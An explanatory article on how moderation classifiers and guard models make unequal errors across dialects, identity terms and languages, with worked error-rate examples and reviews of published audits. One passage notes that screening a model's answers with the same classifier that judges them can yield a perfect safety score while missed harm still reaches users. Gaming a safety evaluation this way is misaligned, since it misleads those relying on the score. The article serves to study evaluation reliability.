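# Unequal error rates in moderation classifiers and trust in AI safety evaluations

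## Moderation classifiers, their two uses and their two kinds of error

A moderation classifier is a program that scores text, images or video for harm and flags whatever scores at or above a set level. Social media platforms run classifiers on users' posts because there are too many for human moderators to read. AI chatbot companies run them on what users type and what the chatbot answers. Researchers also use them to grade AI models in safety tests, and the published safety score is largely a count of what the classifier flagged.

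Moderation classifiers flag some harmless text and pass some harmful text. Both error rates can differ between groups of people and between languages, partly because of the examples a classifier learned from and the labels people gave them. A group that is wrongly flagged more often loses posts and answers it should have kept, while a group whose harmful messages are missed more often gets less protection than the overall figures suggest. When the classifier is used to grade an AI model, these errors also affect the model's safety score.

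### From text to action

A moderation classifier gives a text a score, the operator's software compares the score with a threshold, and the result determines what action follows. OpenAI's free moderation service for developers, for example, gives each text or image a score between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence, and an overall yes-or-no flag. Each score is the classifier's confidence that the category applies. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, but the score alone doesn't determine whether a website should remove the frame. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies and to choose whether to hide the content, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account.

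The operator usually sets the threshold. Discourse, a program for running online forums, can send each post to Perspective API, Google's scorer of "toxic" comments. Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The forum's administrator sets the score at which Discourse flags a post, and another at which it asks writers whether they are sure before they post. The Discourse documentation gives the example of a message telling a friend that the writer loves him, with a swear word for emphasis. At the default settings, the standard model flags this message, but a second model, built to detect only severe toxicity, does not.

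Some filters use more than one cut-off. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that sends prompts with a harm score below 0.3 straight to the language model and blocks those that score 0.9 or more. If a prompt scores in between, the language model writes an answer and the filter scores that too. The user sees the answer only if its score is below 0.5.

Many newer classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained to classify the prompts people send to an AI system, or the system's answers, as safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason at length before answering, describes a guard model that also classifies the reasoning. A guard model may output only a label, with no numerical score. Qwen3Guard, introduced in the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts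 controversial cases as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe, so switching modes has the same effect as moving a threshold.

Whether a flag is a mistake depends on the moderation policy. Qwen3Guard's policy covers demonstrably false information about government actions, but OpenAI's list has no category for it. Flagging a false rumour about a ministry can therefore be correct under Qwen3Guard's policy and a mistake under OpenAI's. An error rate can only be measured against a policy that people have applied to the test items by hand.

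### Filter and judge

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of AI researchers and practitioners in San Francisco, distinguishes classifiers that run "online", while people are using a system, from classifiers that developers run "offline", in training or evaluation. Online classifiers filter what goes into a model and what comes out, and they must be fast because a user is waiting. Offline classifiers can be slower and better, so a developer might run a guard model with one billion parameters in the live product and one with 27 billion offline. Developers also use classifiers to filter the text on which they fine-tune their models. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) lists this use and platform moderation as the two primary applications.

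A filter can redirect a request instead of blocking it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a request triggered one of them, a less capable model answered instead. At first, Anthropic made the biology filtering very broad. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly caught requests that were almost certainly benign, because it judged that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

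The other use is as a judge, a classifier or language model that decides whether a model's answer in a safety test was unsafe. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses software to send a fixed set of prompts to the system under test and pass each prompt and answer to an automatic evaluator, which marks whether the answer violates the benchmark's policy. The percentage of violating answers becomes a grade from Poor to Excellent. That percentage is the unsafe rate, a term that can mean either the share of answers that really are unsafe or the share that the judge reports as unsafe, and the two are easy to confuse.

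Filters and judges are often the same programs. MLCommons considered several guard models as starting points for its evaluator. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models by dialect and harm category, uses Qwen3Guard, whose makers present it mainly as a safeguard for live systems. If a developer screens a model's answers with the same classifier that later judges them, the model could get a perfect score even though every harmful answer the classifier missed would still reach users. To prevent this, MLCommons keeps the exact make-up of its evaluator confidential.

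Some safety tests exclude the filters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports a "safe completion rate", the share of answers and actions that the company's policies do not prohibit. OpenAI ran those tests without the system-level safeguards, so the figures describe the model alone rather than the product with its filters on.

The same mistake can have very different consequences in the two uses. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon still mentions weapons, and OpenAI warns that such a refusal can trigger its moderation classifier. Blocking the refusal in a live chat does little harm to the user, but in a safety test the error makes a safe answer count as unsafe.

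### Counting the errors

"Positive" usually means flagged as harmful or unsafe, just as a positive medical test means that the test found the disease. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* instead calls its safe training examples positive, so a question about baking a cake is a positive example and a question about making a bomb is a negative one. *AILuminate* avoids the ambiguity by using "false-unsafe" for a harmless answer that its evaluator flags (usually called a false positive) and "false-safe" for a harmful answer that it passes (a false negative).

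Suppose two groups each send 10,000 messages through the same filter, and careful reviewers determine that 500 messages in each group are harmful. Each group's base rate, the share of its messages that are harmful, is then 5%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged (true positives) | 300 | 470 |
| Harmful, missed (false negatives) | 200 | 30 |
| Harmless, flagged (false positives) | 190 | 360 |
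| Harmless, passed (true negatives) | 9,310 | 9,140 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | 190 / 9,500 = 2.0% | 360 / 9,500 = 3.8% |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | 200 / 500 = 40% | 30 / 500 = 6% |
| Precision | 300 / 490 = 61% | 470 / 830 = 57% |
| Accuracy | 9,610 / 10,000 = 96.1% | 9,610 / 10,000 = 96.1% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier gets right.

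Accuracy is 96.1% for both groups, but the filter works quite differently for their members. If the groups are two communities whose members mostly write to others in their own community, the filter misses two out of every five harmful messages sent to people in group A. It catches most of the harmful messages sent to people in group B, but flags their harmless messages nearly twice as often as group A's. An error gap is the difference between two groups in FPR or in FNR. Here the gap is 1.8 percentage points in FPR and 34 percentage points in FNR.

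The reason why accuracy conceals all this is plain once the overall error is written as a sum. With *b* for the base rate,

error = *b* × FNR + (1 − *b*) × FPR.

At a base rate of 5%, the FPR has a weight of 0.95 in the overall error rate and the FNR a weight of 0.05, so one point of FPR counts as much as 19 points of FNR. Group A's 170 additional misses exactly offset group B's 170 additional false positives. A program that flagged nothing would still be 95% accurate on these messages.

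Pooling the groups also hides the difference. Over all 20,000 messages, the FPR is 2.9% and the FNR is 23%, but neither group has these rates. Only disaggregated rates, which are reported separately for each group, show the difference.

Papers on guard models often report a single score, F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier catches (1 − FNR). F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. It is 0.61 for group A and 0.71 for group B. The filter flags harmless messages from group B more often than those from group A, but group B's higher F1 makes it look simply better served.

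Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier:

precision = *b* × (1 − FNR) / [*b* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *b*) × FPR].

If only 1% of group B's messages were harmful and the filter kept the same FPR and FNR, precision would fall from 57% to about 20%, so about four in five flags would be wrong. Two groups can therefore have the same error rates but different precision, because a larger share of one group's messages is harmful.

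The share of items that a filter flags is not an error rate either. Anthropic reported at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure combines correct and wrong flags and is a share of all sessions, both harmful and harmless. In the worked example, the filter flags 4.9% of group A's messages and 8.3% of group B's, while the true share of harm is 5% in both. Group A's figure looks almost perfect because the filter wrongly flags nearly as many harmless messages as it misses harmful ones.

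### Kinds of group

A group here is a set of people or texts for which a study computes a rate. Studies define groups in several ways. Some sort texts by the author's identity or dialect, others by the identity a text mentions, regardless of who wrote it, and others by the language of the text.

These divisions overlap only partly, since gay men write about other subjects and other people write about gay men. A classifier that is too sensitive to the word "gay" will flag many harmless texts about gay men, but it may treat a gay man's post about football like any other. A classifier that is too sensitive to the spelling or grammar of a dialect will flag its speakers' posts on any subject. Errors by language raise separate questions, such as how much text in that language the classifier was trained on.

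Research papers do not always separate comments about a group from comments by its members. Achara and Chhabra ask whether classifiers unfairly mark content from minority users as unsafe, but most of the comments they tested are labelled by the gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation that the comment concerns. Rates computed from those labels describe comments about a group. They would describe comments by its members only if the two sets of comments were the same, and the labels do not show whether they are.

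OpenAI treats two of these matters separately in a developer note on its 2024 moderation model. To reduce bias over identity terms, it created artificial training sentences from templates, filling the same slot with a demographic term such as "Latino" to make a hateful sentence or an object such as "black blanket" to make a safe one. It lists improved accuracy across forty languages separately. Progress on identity terms in English would be weak evidence about the model's performance in Hindi, and neither improvement would show how the model handles the everyday English of a particular community.

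In a safety test, AI models write the answers, and the comparison may be between languages, dialects of the prompts, or the models themselves. A judge has differential error when its error rates differ between the things it is used to compare.

### Two senses of trust

Trust in the ordinary sense is an attitude people hold towards a platform, a chatbot or a company. Researchers can study it by asking people how much trust they have or by observing whether they stay. Achara and Chhabra use the word in this sense when they warn that bias in moderation can damage trust in social media platforms.

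Whether people trust a safety figure is a separate question from whether they have good grounds for relying on it. Those grounds depend on the test prompts, the policy, the number of answers and the judge's error rates, not on anyone's opinion of the figure. People can therefore trust a figure too much or too little. A buyer may have full confidence in a score from a judge that misses half the harm in the buyer's language, and a user who has lost several harmless posts to a filter may distrust a safety test that was done well.

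Developers and test makers sometimes state the limits of their own evidence. In a note added to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". In the card, OpenAI also advises against comparing scores directly with those from most earlier cards, because policies, graders and test sets change. *AILuminate* puts an error band around its results to allow for the evaluator's mistakes, and acknowledges that the band can span more than one grade. A company choosing a chatbot may therefore trust a grade of "Good" when the evidence would also fit "Fair".

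## How training data, labels and preprocessing make errors unequal

A developer builds a moderation classifier by collecting text, having people label it as harmful or harmless, using software to convert it into a form the model can process, and training the model until its scores match the labels. Each stage can raise error rates for some groups more than for others, before anyone chooses a threshold.

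### Identity words in the training text

An early, much-cited example came from Jigsaw, the Alphabet unit that made Perspective API. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) described a classifier that gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Its training set was 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labeled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of the discussion.

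The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same proportion, then by Bayes' rule the share of comments with the word "gay" that were toxic was about

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%.

On this data, a program that flagged every comment containing "gay" would have been right more than half the time. It would have been right about 48% of the time for "queer" and 38% for "homosexual". A model that reads whole sentences could in principle tell abuse from ordinary use, but the training text had too few ordinary uses of these words for it to learn the difference.

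To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates, such as "I hate all ..." and "I am a ... person, ask me anything", and filled the gaps with different identity terms. Because the sentences were otherwise identical, any difference in error rates between terms came from the terms themselves. The team then added to the training set 4,620 Wikipedia passages that contained the most affected terms and were presumed harmless. They matched the passages to the comments by length, since toxic comments tend to be short. This reduced the sum of the differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate by 29%. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages slightly increased that sum. The classifier's overall ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones hardly changed.

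Adding less than 4% more data to the training set removed a good part of the problem, though most of it remained. The test sentences were short and formulaic, and the result concerns the words in a text, regardless of who wrote it.

The way researchers collect text can also affect a dialect's share of the training data. Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts, so researchers often search for offensive keywords instead. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, examined five Twitter datasets, one of which Davidson had helped build from an online list of hate-speech terms. That dataset contained a disproportionate number of tweets in African American English, a variety of English used by many Black Americans and some other people. A few keywords common in that dialect accounted for many of these tweets.

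Developers first train language models on huge collections of text, which they filter automatically for quality and toxicity. These filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, according to the review of earlier work in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). Guard models are built from language models, so they may have seen relatively few harmless examples of the dialect.

### Labels on dialect

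Annotators often label tweets with no information about the author or the surrounding conversation. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) argued that this lack of context leads annotators to mistake dialect for offence. Perspective API, whose training labels came from annotators working this way, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless equivalent in African American English, a score of 95%.

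A statistical model estimated from the words of each tweet in two widely used Twitter datasets how likely the tweet was to be in African American English. The estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset of about 25,000 tweets (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one of about 100,000 (r = 0.35). The correlations alone don't prove that the annotators were wrong, because keyword searches influenced which tweets each dataset included.

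Classifiers trained on these labels had very unequal error rates. Among tweets that annotators had not marked as offensive, the first classifier called 46% of those in African American English offensive, against 9% of those in white-aligned English (the language typical of white users). Among tweets not marked as abusive, the second classifier called 26% of those in African American English abusive, against 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. The first classifier also did not flag 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as hateful or offensive, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

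The classifier's accuracy was nevertheless higher for African American English, at 94% against 88%. More than three quarters of the tweets in that dataset are labeled "offensive", so a classifier that overuses the label will often be right. The comparison also assumes that the annotators' labels are correct. If annotators wrongly marked a harmless tweet as offensive and the classifier did too, that counts as a correct decision, so the real false positive rate for African American English could be well above 46%.

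Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets and ran each classifier on other tweets, from users who wrote mostly in black-aligned or mostly in white-aligned language. One classifier called 17% of the black-aligned tweets offensive, against 6.5% of the white-aligned ones. The tweets had no harm labels, so these figures are flag rates and not false positive rates, and part of the difference might come from differences in what the two groups wrote.

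The researchers then compared only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets containing a spelling of the racial slur that Black speakers often use innocuously, most of the gaps shrank, and one classifier labelled 64.5% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech, against 57.8% of black-aligned tweets. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, however, another classifier labelled black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones. Differences in vocabulary therefore explain some of the gap in flag rates, but probably not all of it.

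Comparing tweets by dialect would be expected to give different results from comparing them by the author's race, since many Black authors write in varieties other than African American English. Sap and colleagues ran their first classifier on tweets from people who had reported their own race. On average, it gave "offensive" a probability of 20% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. In a different collection of tweets sorted by dialect, the averages were 39% for African American English and 18.5% for white-aligned English.

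The same team then tested whether more information would change the labels. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race.

| Answers of "yes" for tweets in African American English | Tweet only | Likely dialect shown | Likely race considered |
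|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The changes were statistically significant except for the effect of dialect on whether workers themselves took offence. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The team also had no independent standard for which answers were right. A lower rate of "offensive" labels could mean fewer false positives in the training data, but it could also mean that workers excused some abusive tweets.

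### Who the annotators are

Annotators given the same text and instructions can still disagree, and some of that disagreement correlates with their beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) found that annotators who held more racist views called anti-Black comments toxic less often than other annotators did, and called posts in African American English toxic more often, according to the summary by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). A classifier trained on such annotators' labels would learn to miss abuse aimed at Black people and to flag harmless posts in African American English.

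A classifier can be racially biased even when its training labels come from anti-racist annotators. One of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues tested had labels from feminist and anti-racist activists. The classifier trained on it still classified black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones, although both rates were low (2.3% and 1.2%).

*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, September 2026) estimated how the make-up of a group of moderators affects the people it is supposed to protect. It used 501,540 ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, in which 16,221 American respondents had rated how toxic the comments were and whether a site should remove them. On the same comments, with other characteristics held constant, women wanted removal slightly more often than men (33% against 30%). Asian respondents wanted it most often (39%),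 followed by Black respondents (35%), and white respondents wanted it least often.

The simulation drew teams of 20 moderators from these respondents. It assigned each comment to one team member who had rated it, and removed the comment if that person had wanted it gone. Chen and Lee then used each group's own ratings to calculate how much the removals lowered the average toxicity of the remaining comments. They repeated this 2,000 times for each mix of moderators.

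As the share of men on the moderation team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents got a smaller reduction than others until they made up about 40% of the team, or about 70% when five moderators decided each comment by majority vote. This matters for classifiers because researchers often combine annotators' labels by majority vote, which can erase a minority's view even when the minority is well represented.

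Matching moderators' demographics to the population did not equalise protection either. Chen and Lee built four realistic pools of moderators, including one with the demographics of the American public and one with those of Reddit's moderators. In all four pools, Black respondents had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%.

Chen and Lee did not train a classifier on the simulated decisions, so their figures are not error rates. The collection also includes an unusually large share of contested comments, and the team's make-up would probably matter less on ordinary posts. Their results mostly concern disagreement over what a site should remove. If most Black readers consider a comment harmful and most white readers do not, whether a classifier is wrong to allow it depends on whose standard the policy adopts.

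### Text lost before classification

Even with good labels, errors can be unequal because classifiers may not see the whole text. Language models split text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and many classifiers discard everything beyond a fixed number of tokens. Models split some languages into more tokens than others, so the same limit can remove more text in those languages.

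Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, looked for this effect in MTikGuard, a published classifier meant to make TikTok safer for children. Their November 2026 audit used a reimplementation because MTikGuard's creators had not released their processed data. The system combines video frames with a single block of text containing the speech transcript and any on-screen words. It keeps only the first 64 word pieces of that text.

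The test set had 790 clips: 482 in Vietnamese, 234 in English, and 74 whose language the software could not confidently identify. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for the median English clip. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042).

Subasi and Chudziak attribute the loss to segmentation, because Vietnamese needed 6.9% more word pieces per character and the amount of text did not differ significantly between the languages. But 6.9% seems too little to explain the whole gap, since it would lower the share of text kept in the median English clip only from 76% to about 71%. The Vietnamese clips may also have contained somewhat more text, because a non-significant difference does not prove that the amounts were equal.

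It is also unclear whether the lost text changed any decisions. The classifier wrongly flagged 9.9% of the harmless Vietnamese clips and 8.7% of the harmless English ones. The largest gap in false positive rate was 8 percentage points, between English and the clips with no identified language, which had a rate of 16.7%. But that group had only 12 harmless clips, and the classifier flagged two of them. One more mistake would have raised the rate to 25%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 45%.

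No difference in FPR or FNR between language groups was statistically significant. The researchers calculated that, with so few harmless clips, their test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed. The audit therefore leaves open whether the classifier treats the languages equally. Retraining it with a higher limit would directly test whether the lost text matters, but the researchers did not do this.

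### Dialect in filters for image prompts

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) audited filters that screen prompts for text-to-image models, comparing the same requests in standard English and in five other varieties. The audit started with 2,216 harmful prompts from a safety benchmark and 2,400 harmless ones adapted from photo captions. A language model, GPT-5.4, rewrote each prompt in African American English, Chicano English, Colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English. This produced 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with its standard English version.

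Three filters then scored every prompt: NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a stored list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

| Variety of the prompt | NSFW-T, FPR | NSFW-T, FNR | LatentGuard, FPR | LatentGuard, FNR | OpenAI, FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 28.4% | 3.8% | 62.7% | 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 11.9% | 8.1% | 47.6% | 73.1% |
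| Chicano | 43.8% | 23.9% | 2.8% | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 25.9% | 8.6% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 30.6% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 26.8% | 6.5% | 58.3% | 74.6% |

NSFW-T's false positive rate more than doubled for African American English and nearly tripled for Chicano English. It stayed level for Indian English and fell by almost half for Jamaican English, so departing from standard English did not always raise the rate. OpenAI's service rarely flagged harmless prompts in any variety (about 0.2%), but it missed more of the harmful ones in dialect. It also missed more harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German, and more in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic.

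Kim and colleagues' table shows that LatentGuard missed harmful prompts less often in four of the five dialects than in standard English, but wrongly flagged harmless prompts more often in three of them. They describe LatentGuard as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, although flagging a harmful prompt is correct.

A filter might react to any unusual text, not just dialect. To check this, the researchers added random typing errors to the standard prompts until a language model's numerical representation of the text had moved as far as it did for the dialect version. The typing errors changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, compared with 28 points for Chicano English. This is strong evidence that NSFW-T reacts to features of the dialect text rather than to unusual text in general.

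The control gives weaker support for the other two filters. Typing errors raised LatentGuard's FPR by 2.5 to 5 points, roughly as much as dialect did. OpenAI's detection rate fell by 4.6 points for Jamaican English, and typing errors accounted for 2.8 of those points. They also accounted for a little over a third of its fall for African American English.

A model wrote the dialect prompts and might have changed their meaning or made them cruder. To check, Kim and colleagues had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the prompts back into standard English, and compared the results with the originals. Gemini refused to translate 13 prompts. For the rest, OpenAI's service gave both versions the same flag in 98.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 rated how harmful the picture would be on a five-point scale, and its ratings matched for 94.9% of pairs. A third model judged that 98.5% of pairs had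 the same content.

These checks make a large change in meaning unlikely, but they cannot show that the prompts sound like real speakers, and no native speakers reviewed the prompts. A translator could also have added slang or a mild swear word that the return translation removed, so the comparison would not show it. In one example from the audit, an exhausted boy became "tired as hell". The content check was weakest, at 93%, for harmless prompts in Chicano English, where NSFW-T's FPR also rose most. The size of that increase may partly reflect how GPT-5.4 writes Chicano English rather than how people speak it.

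With no filter, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced images with similar harm scores whether harmless prompts were in standard English or in dialect. PromptGuard, a safeguard that adds a safety instruction to the prompt, distorted more of the harmless images when the prompt was in dialect. Distortion was measured roughly, as a drop in the automatically scored match between image and prompt. By that measure, PromptGuard distorted 20% of the images for standard English prompts and 50% for Chicano English prompts.

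Kim and colleagues then retrained a classifier with the same architecture as NSFW-T on different mixtures of standard and dialect prompts, ten times for each mixture. When trained only on standard English, the classifier averaged 95% accuracy, but its FPRs on the dialects differed from its FPR on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The difference disappeared when the training data contained equal amounts of all six varieties. Even when dialect text made up only 1% of the training prompts, or about 40 prompts across the five dialects, the average difference was below 0.2 points.

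At 0.5%, the difference was 5.2 points. Drawing training examples equally from every combination of variety and label, without adding new examples, reduced it to 3.0. A more complicated method that also focuses on the worst-served group reduced it to 2.9. Results varied so much between training runs that even the improvement from 5.2 to 3.0 is uncertain.

Balanced training fixed over-flagging in this one classifier. The retrained classifier caught harmful prompts equally well in every variety even before balancing, so there was no gap in missed harm to fix. The test was probably also easier than live traffic, where harmless and harmful prompts would be less neatly separated. The harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a safety benchmark, so the classifier could have learned to tell the two sources apart by style. Its accuracy after balanced training was practically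 100%.

The experiment fits the older findings about identity words and dialect if the number of *harmless* examples is what matters. The Twitter dataset built using keywords had plenty of African American English, but most of it was labeled "offensive". More tweets labeled the same way would only have strengthened the association between the dialect and that label.

### Whether wrong flags and missed harm share a cause

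Sabadin and colleagues argue that wrong flags and missed harm both come from judging a message by its words and grammar rather than by what it does. Researchers have usually treated wrong flags as a fairness problem and missed harm as a problem of language coverage. A classifier that relies on words and grammar flags a reclaimed slur because it looks like abuse. It also misses a stranger's friendly request that a child keep a secret, because none of the words look harmful. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" could be part of grooming or come from an older sibling planning a surprise present.

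Much of the evidence on wrong flags fits this account. Dixon's classifier reacted to the word "gay" in harmless sentences, and NSFW-T reacted to dialect far more than to typing errors. Sabadin and colleagues cite an earlier test in which four classifiers flagged most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs but classified harmless profanity almost perfectly. They attribute the difference to harmless training text, where swearing for emphasis is common and reclaimed slurs are not.

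The evidence that the *same* groups suffer both wrong flags and missed harm is weaker. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that this is an inference, since most studies of wrong flags concern varieties of English and most studies of missed harm concern languages with little training data. When they tested five systems in eleven languages, they found one system where Arabic had both the most wrong flags and unusually poor protection.

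When a single classifier makes more of one error for a group, it often makes fewer of the other. Sap's first classifier wrongly flagged more tweets in African American English but missed less of what annotators had marked as harmful. NSFW-T shows the same pattern for that dialect, as if the dialect's features raised the score of every prompt, harmful or not. This is still reliance on surface form, but it leads to over-moderation of one group rather than both errors at once. A Black user could still experience both if one company's filter over-flags their posts and another's under-protects them.

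Errors can also have causes other than surface form. A limit of 64 word pieces removes text from longer comments before the model classifies them. Annotators may understand exactly what a comment does and still disagree about whether it should stay online.

All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in conversations, and they declare an interest in the field adopting their view. They have not tested whether a classifier built around behaviour would treat languages more evenly, because suitable test sets for grooming, coercion and scams do not yet exist. Their advice to measure both errors after every correction holds even if their theory is wrong. For instance, raising NSFW-T's threshold for African American English would let through many harmless prompts that the filter now blocks, but also some harmful ones.

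## How a single threshold divides errors between groups

A single threshold treats all texts with the same score alike, but error rates can still differ between groups because the classifier may give one group's texts higher scores than another's. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives an example from toxic-bert, an older open-source toxicity classifier. A sentence about a "Christian guy" pointing a gun at a woman scores 0.68, and the same sentence about a "Muslim guy" scores 0.90. A threshold of 0.7 therefore flags only the sentence about the Muslim man.

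### Shifted scores and poor ranking

Suppose a classifier scores messages from three groups, X, Y and Z. Within each group, the scores of harmless messages and of harmful messages each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the averages differ.

| Group | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | Threshold | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2% | 16% |
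| Y | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 16% | 2% |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2% | 16% |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2% | 84% |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% | 16% |

In group X, a threshold of 0.5 is two standard deviations above the average score for harmless messages and one below the average for harmful messages, so the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and misses 16% of harmful ones. Group Y's scores are all 0.1 higher, which puts the same threshold one standard deviation above its harmless average and two below its harmful average. The classifier therefore wrongly flags 16% of group Y's harmless messages and misses 2% of its harmful ones. Raising group Y's threshold to 0.6 gives it the same error rates as group X.

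No threshold separates group Z's harmful messages from its harmless ones well, because the harmful ones score only slightly higher. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the harmless messages misses most of the harmful ones. A different threshold corrects the shift in group Y's scores, but group Z needs a better classifier or human review because the current classifier ranks its messages poorly.

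A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. In the example it is 0.98 within groups X and Y and 0.76 within group Z. Poor ranking lowers the AUC within a group, but a shift leaves it unchanged because all the group's scores move together. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues therefore also computed the AUC between harmless texts that mention a group and harmful texts from the rest of the data. A low AUC here means that the group's harmless texts score too high.

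On simple template sentences containing the word "homosexual", Perspective API's first toxicity model had an AUC of 0.98, so it almost always scored the harmful ones above the harmless ones. When harmless sentences containing the word were compared with harmful sentences from the rest of the data, the AUC was only 0.43, which means the harmless sentence scored higher more than half the time. A separate threshold for sentences containing the word would have removed most of the errors. Jigsaw instead added harmless training text, and a later version of the model reached 0.91 on the same comparison.

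Real comments were harder to rank. In short comments that mentioned homosexuality, the first model's scores for harmless and toxic comments overlapped almost entirely, so a new threshold would have helped little. The later model separated these comments somewhat better.

Ghimire's main test shows how easy it is to confuse the two faults. He ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English, and plotted the false positive rate for each set at every threshold from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard American English, and the false positive rate was higher for African American English at every threshold except the extremes. Ghimire concludes that no threshold is fair.

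That is true of a single shared threshold, but using a different threshold for each group would make the FPRs equal if both were chosen where the same horizontal line meets the two curves. The plot cannot show how much harm the classifier would then miss, because Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and measured no FNR. The scores for tweets in African American English might only be shifted, or the classifier might also rank those tweets poorly. Some of the 20,000 tweets may have been abusive, so the curves show flag rates rather than true FPRs. A statistical model inferred the dialects, and nobody checked them by hand.

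### What unequal base rates make unavoidable

Even a classifier that ranks every group's texts equally well cannot have the same FPR, FNR and precision for two groups with different base rates, unless it makes no wrong flags at all. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this from the definitions of the rates. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision, with *b* for the base rate, gives

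FPR = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a filter has a precision of 80% and an FNR of 20% for two groups that each send 10,000 messages. In the first group, which has a base rate of 10%, the filter catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful messages. At 80% precision, it also wrongly flags 200 of the 9,000 harmless ones, an FPR of 2.2%. In the second group, which has a base rate of 20%, it catches 1,600 of the 2,000 harmful messages and wrongly flags 400 of the 8,000 harmless ones, an FPR of 5.0%. A harmless message is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged if it comes from the second group.

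The operator can choose which rate differs, though. If the filter's results for the group with a 10% base rate stay as they are, these are the options for the other group:

| Rates kept equal between the groups | Precision | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and FNR | 80% | 5.0% | 20% |
| Precision and FPR | 80% | 2.2% | 64% |
| FPR and FNR | 90% | 2.2% | 20% |

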